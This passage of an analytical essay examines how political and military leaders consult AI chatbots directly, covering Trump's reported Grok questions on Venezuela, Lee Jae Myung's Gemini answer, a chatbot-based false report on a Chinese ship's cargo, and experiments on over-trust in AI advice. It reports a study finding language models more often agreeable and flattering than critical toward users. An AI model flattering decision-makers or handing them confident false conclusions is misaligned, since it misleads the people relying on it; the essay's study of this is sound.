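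An earlier study, *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, used a sister model called C-ROADS and asked people the same questions before and after a session. Some questions tested whether they understood that carbon dioxide builds up in the air like water in a bath, where the level keeps rising as long as more flows in than drains out. The average score on these questions rose from 33% to 50%. This is a useful gain on a difficult idea, but a lot of misunderstanding remained right after the session.

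These studies found that people learned from the simulators and cared more afterwards, but none measured over-trust. To measure it, researchers would have to test whether a senator knows which of the simulator's results are shaky and relies on those less. The tweet study's control group had not used En-ROADS, so the study cannot show whether moving the sliders works better than hearing the same results from an analyst. No one can yet check the projections for 2100 against what happens, whereas Churchill could check a report about a convoy.

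### When direct access helped

Churchill did better with decrypts that recorded something concrete, such as an order to move tanks, than with those that recorded a German opinion about German morale. He also had years of practice and quick feedback. The officials who heard the Iraq briefing had neither when judging the reported Prague meeting, which took years to disprove. En-ROADS gives users instant feedback on how the model responds to a change, which can teach them a great deal about the model but not whether it is right.

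It also helped when the experts could still object. Wavell warned against the second attack, and although Churchill overruled him, he did so knowing of the objection. The agencies could not object when Feith's staff criticised them to White House officials, because they did not know about the meeting. Experts' objections can be wrong, but a leader loses little by hearing them. British intelligence was wrong about Hitler's plans for Russia, but that did not stop Churchill from warning Stalin.

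The leaders' motives are harder to separate from their choice to go around their analysts. Trump wanted to reopen the economy, Churchill wanted Wavell to attack, and both had access to material that seemed to support what they already wanted. A leader who goes around the analysts because their answer is unwelcome will probably stop looking once a more welcome one turns up, and any source that offers many answers makes a welcome one easier to find.

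A few famous cases like these cannot show how often direct access goes wrong. Suppose leaders look at raw material 500 times and it misleads them 25 times, or 5% of the time. Inquiries and historians are likely to write about the disasters. If they record 20 of the 25 failures but only 5 of the 475 harmless cases, 80% of the recorded cases will be failures. Biased sources can also make direct access look better than it was. Much of the evidence about Churchill comes from historians writing in a magazine for his admirers, and En-ROADS has been studied partly by its own developers.

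Even if the true rate were 5%, it would mean little without the same rate for leaders who relied on their analysts. That second rate would have to include the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

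## How are leaders now using language models without analysts?

A leader needs only a phone to question a language model, whereas Churchill needed codebreakers to produce his decrypts and members of Congress needed a team of modellers to build En-ROADS. Several office-holders have said that they question language models themselves, but few have shown what they asked or what answer they got. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, leaks and accidental disclosures.

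Some leaders question chatbots themselves, while others rely on staff to do it. A politician whose assistant asks the chatbot still has an intermediary, but the assistant may know no more than the politician about where the answer came from.

| User | Language model | Reported use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, US president | Grok | Asked about his presidency, his legacy and Venezuela | One unnamed official who was present |
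| Lee Jae Myung, South Korean president | Gemini | Asked about the law on who attends his cabinet | The answer, which he posted himself |
| Ulf Kristersson, as Swedish prime minister | ChatGPT and Le Chat | Sought second opinions | His own interview |
| Maj. Gen. William Taylor, US Army | "Chat" | Sought help with decisions | His own remarks to reporters |
| Tommy Tuberville, US senator | ChatGPT | Learned about health programmes | His own interview |
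| Staff of Anna Paulina Luna, US representative | Claude | Helped to write a summary of an amendment | Text they left in by mistake |
| Analyst at US Special Operations Command | Unnamed chatbot | Identified a ship's cargo and drafted the report | Four unnamed sources |

Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat quite often, to ask what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said that he did not enter sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden, objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT". Asking for the opposite case is sensible, and good analysts make that case for their leaders. But a chatbot can argue against any policy, good or bad, so Kristersson still had to judge whether its argument was sound.

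Taylor commanded the Eighth Army, the American force in South Korea. In October 2025 he told reporters that "Chat and I are really close lately" and that he wanted to make better decisions at the right time. He could have meant anything from drafting emails to planning supplies, and his remarks do not establish that he asked a chatbot about a military operation.

*Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) gives two examples from Congress. Tuberville said he consulted ChatGPT on long drives to learn about issues such as Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes. The public learned that Luna's office had used a chatbot only because her staff forgot to delete some of its text, which suggests that much staff use goes unnoticed.

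### Trump's questions to Grok

The best-known case, also one of the hardest to check, is a private meeting between Trump and Elon Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. According to *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME profile of the president, Trump spent hours there asking Grok, Musk's chatbot, about his presidency and legacy.

*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Trump asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok's answer described Maduro as repressive and deeply unpopular, and predicted that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. The next month, American forces seized Maduro on Trump's orders, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials said Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

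TIME's account of Grok's answer comes from one unnamed official who was in the room. Cortellessa's *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (2026) repeated the story at the end of October with the same source. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) points out that the original article included no reply from the White House, Musk or his company about the exchange. Nobody has published the conversation.

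AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that the White House did not immediately respond to questions. An official told Politico, without confirming or denying the conversation, that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. A few weeks before the TIME article, reporters on Air Force One had asked Trump about his use of AI. "I use AI. Yes, I do," he said, but he would not say how.

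Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026) addresses whether the answer led to the raid, and AFP says no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he met Musk, so he probably did not get the idea of using force from Grok. The official also described a prediction about public feeling rather than advice to capture anyone. The prediction may still have removed one reason to hesitate, which nobody can rule out without a record of Trump's thinking.

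In his question, Trump took the capture's success for granted and asked only about the public's first reaction, not whether the Venezuelan army would resist or who would govern afterwards. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, so his government survived his downfall. An analyst who knew Venezuela might have broadened the question to cover the following six months. Other advisers may well have done so in other meetings, since Trump heard about Venezuela from more than one chatbot conversation.

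Grok's success is also weak evidence that it is good at forecasting. In a country of nearly 30 million people with an unpopular ruler, a prediction that "many" will celebrate is hard to get wrong. Even a correct answer to a harder question should raise a leader's confidence in the model only a little. Suppose Trump initially thought it equally likely that Grok got 90% or 60% of such forecasts right. One correct forecast should raise the probability of the 90% record from 50% to 60%, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the question was so easy that Grok would have got it right in either case, its success should not have changed his estimate at all.

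It is unclear who was celebrating. TIME mentioned crowds in the streets without specifying where. Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump on 28 October 2026 and described those celebrating as Venezuelan exiles in the United States. Exiles have more reason than most to welcome a dictator's fall, so their celebrations are poor evidence of what people in Caracas felt.

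In their letter (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026), Raskin and Garcia asked Trump to preserve his exchanges with chatbots and arrange a briefing by 11 November. They objected that he had consulted Grok, but not Congress, about an attack on Venezuela. They also argued that a chatbot's owner can change its answers. In July 2025 Grok had praised Hitler after Musk altered it to stop it giving "politically correct" responses. They added that Musk has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies.

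The argument about ownership is good in general. The officials at the 2002 Iraq briefing depended on Feith's staff to select the reports, and Trump depended on a company whose owner was sitting with him. But the letter contains no evidence that anyone had biased this answer, and making the capture sound popular would have been an odd way for Musk to please China.

### Lee's answer from Gemini

South Korea's case is much easier to examine, because the president published the answer himself. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) describes the dispute. The country had just set up a Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, and on 20 October 2026 its first chief, Kim Ji-yong, attended a cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung, which heads of investigative bodies had not usually done. The opposition complained that he should keep his distance because the agency might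 one day have to investigate the president or his government.

The next day Lee posted on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to the Google chatbot's answer, the claim that the heads of the agency and the Prosecution Service should stay away contradicted the Government Organization Act, which places both bodies under the president's authority.

Opposition politicians asked Gemini too and got answers they preferred:

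- Kim Jae-won, of the People Power Party, received a warning that people might see the agency's independence as compromised.
- Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary hearing that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate.
- Na Kyung-won shared an answer in which presidential supervision could threaten the investigators' neutrality. She accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

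Others moved on to President Lee's own criminal trials, which the courts had halted when he became president. The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, said Gemini's response was that the trials should of course resume. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of a smaller opposition party, asked why the country should not just replace the president with Gemini.

Lee replied that he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to show that the criticism contradicted basic facts and logic. He thought keeping the chiefs out of public meetings would not make them neutral. His public relations secretary, Sung Ki-hong, told reporters that the president "was not asking AI about how to govern" and had only checked facts about the law.

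This defence is plausible. Lee is a lawyer by training and had been calling for the chiefs to attend since January, so he had already made the decision when he used Gemini to win an argument. But Sung also said that people could easily verify the constitution and the act by asking Gemini. A chatbot's summary of a law still has to be checked against the law itself, which people can read directly.

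The answers also conflict less than the politicians suggested. Lee asked whether the act puts the agency under the president, which is a question of law. His critics asked whether its chief's presence at cabinet looks bad, which is a question about public trust. The act could place the agency under Lee's authority, and it could still be unwise for the chief to attend cabinet. Lee and his critics reached different answers largely because they had chosen different questions. A legal adviser could have told Lee that he had settled the easier one.

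Wording may not explain every difference. Han cites an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, in which Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler noted that chatbots can answer identical questions differently. Anyone could separate the two causes by asking Gemini Lee's exact question 20 times, then Na's 20 times. If the answers differed much more between the two sets than within each, the wording was responsible. Nobody involved seems to have tried this.

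In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (November 2026), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo made a general version of Na's complaint, warning that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Her earlier book, *Knowing the Adversary*, argued that leaders judge a rival's intentions largely from personal impressions, while intelligence agencies look more at military capabilities. If so, leaders were already inclined to set their analysts' indicators aside, and a chatbot gives them a respectable-looking reason to do so.

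The Korean answers fit her warning, since each one supported a position that the politician who published it already held. But they are a biased sample, because a politician who got an unwelcome answer from Gemini had no reason to post it. Trump's case fits less well than it first appears to, because many independent observers would have made the same prediction as the chatbot about Maduro's unpopularity.

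Lee's openness let his critics test his answer within a day and point out what his question had left out. Trump's exchange came to light ten months later, long after the raid, and critics still have only a summary of it.

### An analyst's chatbot and a Chinese ship

Raskin and Garcia gave another example of what could go wrong, which involved an analyst. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

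*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the most detailed summary of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced a wrong conclusion about what was on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

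Officials caught the mistake just before the operation, when they "dug deeper" into the report, according to the CNN text excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material. By then, armed troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air. CNN does not identify the officials or explain what made them look again, so it is hard to know whether a routine check worked or the military was lucky.

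The story relies on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon did not answer CNN either.

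Raskin and Garcia used the episode to argue that Trump should not rely on a chatbot, but it is at least as much of a problem for people who would rather he relied on analysts. The commanders had an analyst as an intermediary, who failed to notice that the cargo was wrong and passed the claim on in a form that made it look better founded than it was. This is another case of uncertainty absorption, but the modellers who wrote "16 to 28 days" knew why their range was wide, whereas this analyst may never have had any doubts to pass on. The analyst had a producer's job title but was in the position of a committed user in MacKenzie's trough.

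The commanders were arguably worse off than a leader who asks a chatbot directly. Trump at least knew he was reading Grok's answer, while the commanders seem to have thought they were reading an ordinary intelligence report and so did not know to be wary of a chatbot.

The same story is also the best recent argument for keeping people between a model and a decision. Officials with access to the underlying intelligence stopped the boarding in time, providing an independent check that is missing when a leader consults a model alone. But this safeguard was not reliable. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the services had no common rules for catching them. Schuler notes that different military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures.

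Raskin and Garcia also cited an American strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed at least 123 children. They quoted a Bloomberg report that blamed the strike partly on the military's "overreliance" on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives a more specific explanation, based on Los Angeles Times reporting. Investigators found that the two central failures were that the military missed an intelligence analyst's note that the building was a school, and that its computer systems did not share information with one another.

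The two explanations are compatible, since officers who relied less on automated target selection might have had time to find the note. But the analyst in this case had noticed and recorded the problem, and the warning got no further than the doubts about Curveball before the Iraq war. AFP points out that neither the ship incident nor the school incident shows that Grok had any role in military decisions.

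### Cuts to analytic staff

Leaders may also hear less from analysts because there are fewer of them. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon unit set up in 1973 to compare American and rival military strength over the long term. He also asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with the department's priorities.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced she would cut more than 40% of the staff in her office, which coordinates the work of the other intelligence agencies. The units she closed included one that prepared long-range forecasts of world affairs. Earlier that year she had dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments. The council had recently concluded that Maduro's government was probably not directing the Venezuelan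 gang Tren de Aragua, contradicting a claim Trump had used to justify deportations. Gabbard's office said it was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics saw the dismissals as an example of it.

The cuts came before Trump's reported questions to Grok. Officials justified the cuts by citing cost, duplication and political bias, and did not argue that a chatbot could take over the work. The 40% figure overstates the loss of analysis because many of Gabbard's employees were coordinators and administrators, and most American intelligence analysts work for other agencies such as the CIA and the DIA.

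Even so, the dismissals could affect what a president hears about Venezuela more than any chatbot does. An analyst who has seen two superiors lose their jobs after an unwelcome assessment has a reason to soften the next one. If presidents make worse decisions after 2025, it will be hard to tell how much is due to chatbots, smaller staffs or analysts' fear of losing their jobs. These causes can also reinforce each other, because a leader who gets less from analysts has more reason to ask a chatbot.

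### Do chatbots replace briefings or add to them?

In these cases, chatbots appear to add to the advice that leaders receive, and none of these leaders is known to have dismissed an analyst in favour of one. Trump still has the CIA, the military staffs and the President's Daily Brief, the agencies' intelligence summary for him. The raid on Caracas needed intelligence officers and planners regardless of Grok's answer. Kristersson spoke of a second opinion, which implies that he already had a first. Lee has government lawyers, and Taylor had staff officers at his headquarters.

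A chatbot can be a very useful extra source for leaders. It is available at midnight, they can ask it naive questions without embarrassment, and it has no budget to defend. A minister who has read up on a subject with a chatbot may ask the analysts harder questions the next morning, as the WMD Commission wanted President Bush to do.

But a briefing restrains a leader only if the leader pays attention to it. Politico counted only about a dozen in-person sessions of the daily brief between Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and early May, although officials can also brief him by phone or in other meetings. He reportedly spent hours with Grok, which is a large amount of a president's time. A new source can also displace existing ones even if nobody abolishes them, as Hassett's curve may have displaced the epidemiologists' forecasts in 2020.

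A historian would need three facts that aren't public to find out which of these happened with Venezuela: what the analysts told Trump about the aftermath of a capture, whether he read it, and whether he asked Grok before or after.

A second opinion is less useful if it comes from the same source as the first. Suppose an analyst and a chatbot each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they will be right about 94% of the time (64 cases out of 68). If the analyst instead got the answer from the same chatbot, the two will nearly always agree, but the answer will still be right only 80% of the time. A commander who had checked the report on the Chinese ship by asking the analyst's chatbot might have received the same false answer and ordered the boarding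 with more confidence.

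## Do people over-trust a model more when they consult it alone?

Nobody can rerun Trump's session with Grok with a Venezuela specialist in the room, but experimenters can make similar comparisons on a smaller scale. They give some people advice from a machine and others advice from a person, or from both, and count the good and bad decisions that follow. The results conflict, partly because the experiments make different comparisons and partly because the machine's advice varied in quality.

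### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

In a 2025 Harvard Business Review article, three business-school researchers, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders, reported an experiment with more than 300 managers and executives. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), they showed participants a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, the chipmaker, and asked each for a private forecast of the price a month later. They then randomly assigned some to discuss the forecast with colleagues in small groups and the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to colleagues. Everyone then gave a second forecast.

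The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, and the discussion groups lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts turned out less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' forecasts had improved. ChatGPT users also became more likely to name a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion groups became less likely to.

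This is good evidence that senior people can do worse after consulting a language model alone, but it concerns a single stock. Extra optimism is a mistake only if the price falls short of the forecast, and if Nvidia had soared, the same $5.11 might have improved the forecasts. The version of ChatGPT in the study also had no live market data. The advice itself was partly at fault. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models extend recent trends too far when forecasting share returns, and that their confidence intervals are too narrow.

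A bigger problem for the question about analysts is that colleagues replaced ChatGPT, so no group received its answer through someone who could interpret or question it. There was also no group that thought again alone for the same length of time, so it is hard to say how much of the discussion groups' improvement came from the discussion.

A more recent experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), did include people who consulted nobody. It offered online participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. It randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another participant or with no one. The final sample of 572 included the human advisers. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money.

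This experiment can't measure over-trust because there is no correct donation, but it does show that people may like a chatbot's advice without acting on it. In an earlier study with a similar result, *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not predict how they used the advice. A president who calls Grok ingenious may therefore rely on it less than his praise suggests.

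A person who consults a chatbot alone may hear mostly what they already think, although human advisers flatter their superiors too. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 decision problems that economists often study. Participants said which way they were leaning, discussed the problem with a language model and then decided. In all 30 problems, the model was more often agreeable than disagreeable, and more often flattering than critical. Na Kyung-won accused President Lee of getting a biased answer by asking a biased question, but a neutral question might also have produced one if Gemini could infer which answer he wanted.

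### Why both errors count

The amount of bad advice a leader rejects is not enough to judge an analyst by, because a leader who rejects everything avoids all the bad advice but also loses all the good. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output.

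Some invented numbers show how the two errors trade off. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a leader who rejects its advice and decides unaided is right half the time. Alone, the leader follows right advice in 90% of cases and wrong advice in 60%. An analyst who casts doubt on everything lowers those rates to 70% and 40%. Out of 100 decisions, the leader gets this many right:

| How the leader gets it right | Alone | With the doubting analyst |
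|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 72 | 56 |
| Rejects right advice but decides correctly anyway | 4 | 12 |
| Rejects wrong advice and decides correctly | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 80 | 74 |

The analyst has cut over-trust from 60% to 40% but made the leader's decisions worse. The leader now also rejects more of the right advice, which is four times as common here as wrong advice.

The result depends on the model's accuracy, p, the share of questions it gets right. The leader decides correctly in 0.2 + 0.75p of cases when alone and 0.3 + 0.55p with the analyst. The two are equal when p is 0.5. Blanket doubt helps below that point and does increasing harm as p rises above it.

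An analyst who can tell good answers from bad ones is much more useful. If the leader still follows right advice 90% of the time but follows wrong advice only 40% of the time, correct decisions rise from 80 to 82 in 100. To improve decisions when the model is right 80% of the time, the analyst must reduce how often the leader follows wrong advice by more than four percentage points for each point by which the leader follows right advice less often. When the model is right 95% of the time, the reduction must be more than 19 points.

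The analyst's job gets harder as models improve, and the leader may become less vigilant at the same time, because a long run of good answers gives them little reason to check the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

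The example also counts all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't in politics. The leader makes 20 mistakes alone, 12 of them by following wrong advice, and 26 with the doubting analyst, 8 of them by following wrong advice. If following wrong advice does two and a half times as much harm as any other mistake, the two arrangements do equal harm overall. If it does more, the doubting analyst is worth having despite the extra mistakes. Boarding a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error could well be that much worse than letting a suspicious ship pass, although letting through real parts for a nuclear weapon would be very bad too.

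### Adding a second opinion

An earlier study by Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), *Does More Advice Help?*, tested a situation much like that of the doubting analyst. They asked online workers to judge whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's answer for each review, and 15 of the 20 answers were right. Some also saw the judgement of another worker, who had not seen the AI's answer.

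In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion made participants less likely to follow the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Lu and colleagues varied how often the second opinion agreed with the AI, from 77% of reviews down to 30%, and both effects were strongest when agreement was lowest. A disagreeing peer reduced reliance by about as much whether the AI was right or wrong.

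With an AI that is right 75% of the time, over-reliance has to fall by three percentage points to offset each point of added under-reliance. Over-reliance fell by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations, and under-reliance rose by 0.14 to 0.22. These units don't convert neatly into percentage points, but a fall only about twice the size of the rise helps explain why accuracy did not improve.

Participants moved away from the AI even when the second opinions were very poor. There were only two possible answers, so the peers who agreed with the AI on 30% of the reviews can have been right on at most 55%.

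In a second experiment, with 516 people, some of the second opinions were described as coming from another AI model. That made no significant difference, so participants seem to have responded to the disagreement regardless of who disagreed. Two of the four groups with second opinions were less accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer.

The participants had little reason to try hard. They earned $1.20 plus a bonus of up to $1, and the median time for the first experiment was 176 seconds. The reviews were 280 to 300 words each, so at least half the participants would have had to read nearly 2,000 words a minute to finish them. Most were probably comparing two opinions about a text they had barely read. We would hope that a president reads more carefully, but a busy leader may not read the evidence either.

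In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, 336 participants could request a second opinion when they wanted one. Among those who asked at least once, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the peers giving the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who ask may be more careful to begin with, so this result is less certain than those from random assignment.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, replaced the human peer with additional AI systems and gave people advice from these panels in experiments on three tasks. Small panels led to more accurate decisions than a single AI did, but larger panels brought no further gain. People relied too much on panels that largely agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. A leader without an analyst could therefore get some benefit from asking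 several chatbots, as long as the chatbots don't all make the same mistakes.

### Does knowing about AI help?

If people who understand AI trust it about the right amount, leaders could learn to do without some of their analysts' warnings. The largest study of this was done before most people used chatbots. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The study also scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

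People with the least AI background switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. This pattern is close to an inverted version of MacKenzie's trough. The usual explanation is that a little knowledge makes people confident before they have learned where a technology fails.

The fall in switching is less certain than the rise. Horowitz and Kahn's published coefficients give a curve that peaks at about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 and falls to 16% only at 1. Their highest-scoring participant had 0.86, where the curve is at roughly 20%, about where it started. Average switching also fell among people with a lot of AI background before any statistical adjustment, but there were few such people, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

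People can also switch from a wrong answer to a right one, so switching does not necessarily show over-trust. A more useful result is that, among people who had done badly in practice rounds, those with more AI background were better at knowing when to switch. Their accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 70%. This suggests that knowledge of AI can help people tell good advice from bad when they are unsure of themselves.

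Kahn and colleagues followed this up in May 2025 with a study of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They gave the cadets the same aircraft task and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison included only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer by eye.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
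|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, share of all rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong advice, estimated share of rounds where the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right advice, share of all rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. Kahn and colleagues read the last row as equal "algorithm aversion", meaning that both groups rejected right advice equally often. The 45% figure is hard to interpret. The advice was right in about half the rounds, so 45% of all rounds is roughly nine-tenths of the rounds with right advice. Judging by the number of rounds, the analysis also seems to include every easier round with AI advice, whatever the participant had first answered. If so, many of these participants had probably already given the right answer and had no need to switch.

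The cadets knew much more about AI than the public did, but this does not seem to be why they did better. AI background no longer predicted who followed wrong advice once Kahn and colleagues controlled for whether a person was a cadet or a member of the public. Military training may have helped, and so may the kind of person West Point admits. Timing may also have mattered, since the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI mistakes familiar.

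The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst made little difference to either group. A good intermediary gives a leader this sort of information about testing, so it is encouraging that future officers use it. In this experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so heeding it could not make the cadets more accurate.

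*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) surveyed public-sector workers in several countries and found that 75% of those who used generative AI were optimistic about it in their field, compared with under 40% of non-users. Optimists may be more willing to try it, and the survey did not test whether people followed the AI's wrong answers.

### Professionals who ignored good advice

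*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports an earlier experiment in which national-security professionals made the opposite mistake. Logg and colleagues recruited 70 professionals, mostly US government employees or contractors, and 301 online workers. Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photograph and judged the probability of three events, such as Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. They then saw advice attributed to either an algorithm or other people, and could revise their answers.

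Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice. A minister who expects the hospital beds to last 20 days, hears "30 days" and settles on 23 has moved three-tenths of the way, which is about typical in research on advice. The online workers gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The gap between the two groups was moderately large, at 0.6 standard deviations.

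This made the professionals less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice came from people, but the online workers did better when it came from an algorithm. However, there were only three forecasts, and the advice was bad on one of them. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and this happened on 29 December, so anyone who ignored the advice and chose a higher number was right to do so.

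The cadets and the professionals behaved more alike than the two studies' conclusions suggest. Both groups took less advice than ordinary people did, and it mattered little to them whether the advice came from a machine. The cadets' reluctance looked like good judgement because their AI was right only half the time, the accuracy at which doubting all advice does no harm in the invented example. Logg's professionals were similarly reluctant, but they looked stubborn because most of the advice they received was better than that. Today's language models are right far more than half the time on many subjects, so a leader who copied the professionals would be making a serious mistake.

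Office-holders sometimes accept expert help. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* found that legislators had inaccurate and biased beliefs about how much various policies would cost or save, but that their beliefs became more accurate after they received expert research. The study did not involve AI and was not designed to test whether legislators would spot bad research.

### A banker between the AI and the customer

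The closest thing to an experiment with an intermediary is *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted with a large German savings bank. Some of the investment advice came from an AI system alone, and some came from a human banker who worked with the AI and had the final say. The researchers measured how closely customers followed each kind of advice.

The bankers made customers follow the advice more, without making the advice worse. HEC Paris, the business school where two of the researchers work, attributes this to customers feeling more comfortable with their decision when a person was involved.

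This goes against the idea that an intermediary restrains trust. The banker's presence helps customers when it leads them to follow sound advice more closely, but the same reassurance would make them follow bad advice more closely too, much as the analyst's report on the Chinese ship reassured the commanders.

A banker's job also differs from an analyst's. The bankers could change the advice before the customer saw it, but an analyst should also tell the leader how far to trust the result. A bank has a commercial interest in customers feeling comfortable about investing, whereas an analyst who says "16 to 28 days, because we have too few case counts" is trying to make the minister slightly less confident in the estimate.

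### The missing experiment

None of these experiments randomly assigned decision-makers to consult a language model alone or through an analyst and counted how often they followed the model's right and wrong answers. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run.

The participants should be serving officials and military officers. Each would answer 20 questions of the kind that leaders ask, such as whether an emergency ward will open in time or whether a ship's cargo matches its manifest. The researchers would take the questions from real cases and change the details so that nobody could recall the outcome. They would collect a language model's answers in advance and pick 16 right ones and four wrong ones, so that everyone saw the same output. Then they would assign each participant at random to one of four conditions:

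- the model's answer alone
- the answer with a standard warning that the model is wrong one time in five
- the answer and five minutes with a colleague who has no special knowledge
- the answer and five minutes with an analyst who has studied the data behind the question

The analysts would not know which answers were wrong. If they helped no more than the standard warning, they would be adding doubt without telling good answers from bad. If they helped no more than the colleague, the benefit would come from talking to someone, an explanation the Nvidia experiment could not rule out. Participants would also say how sure they were of each decision, so researchers could check their calibration as well as their choices.

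To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 74% correct, the researchers would need about 770 decisions in each condition, or around 40 people answering 20 questions each. In practice they would need more decisions, because one person's answers tend to be similar. They would also need many analysts, since the results from only two would mainly reflect how good those two were. Half the analysts could work with the data and rerun a decision model themselves, while the others received only a finished summary. That would test whether MacKenzie's pattern holds for analysts.

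Random assignment matters throughout. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a trial of generative AI with public-sector staff, the organisers mostly let people choose between a document task and a data task so that fewer would drop out. Technical staff disproportionately chose the data task, and even participants working without AI scored well on it. If officials could choose whether to have an analyst, the more cautious ones might choose to, and the results would then overstate how much analysts reduce over-trust.

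Fixed answers would leave out one of the intermediary's most important tasks, turning a worry into a good question. A second version could let participants question the language model themselves, with or without an analyst beside them. This would be more realistic but harder to score, because participants would get different answers.

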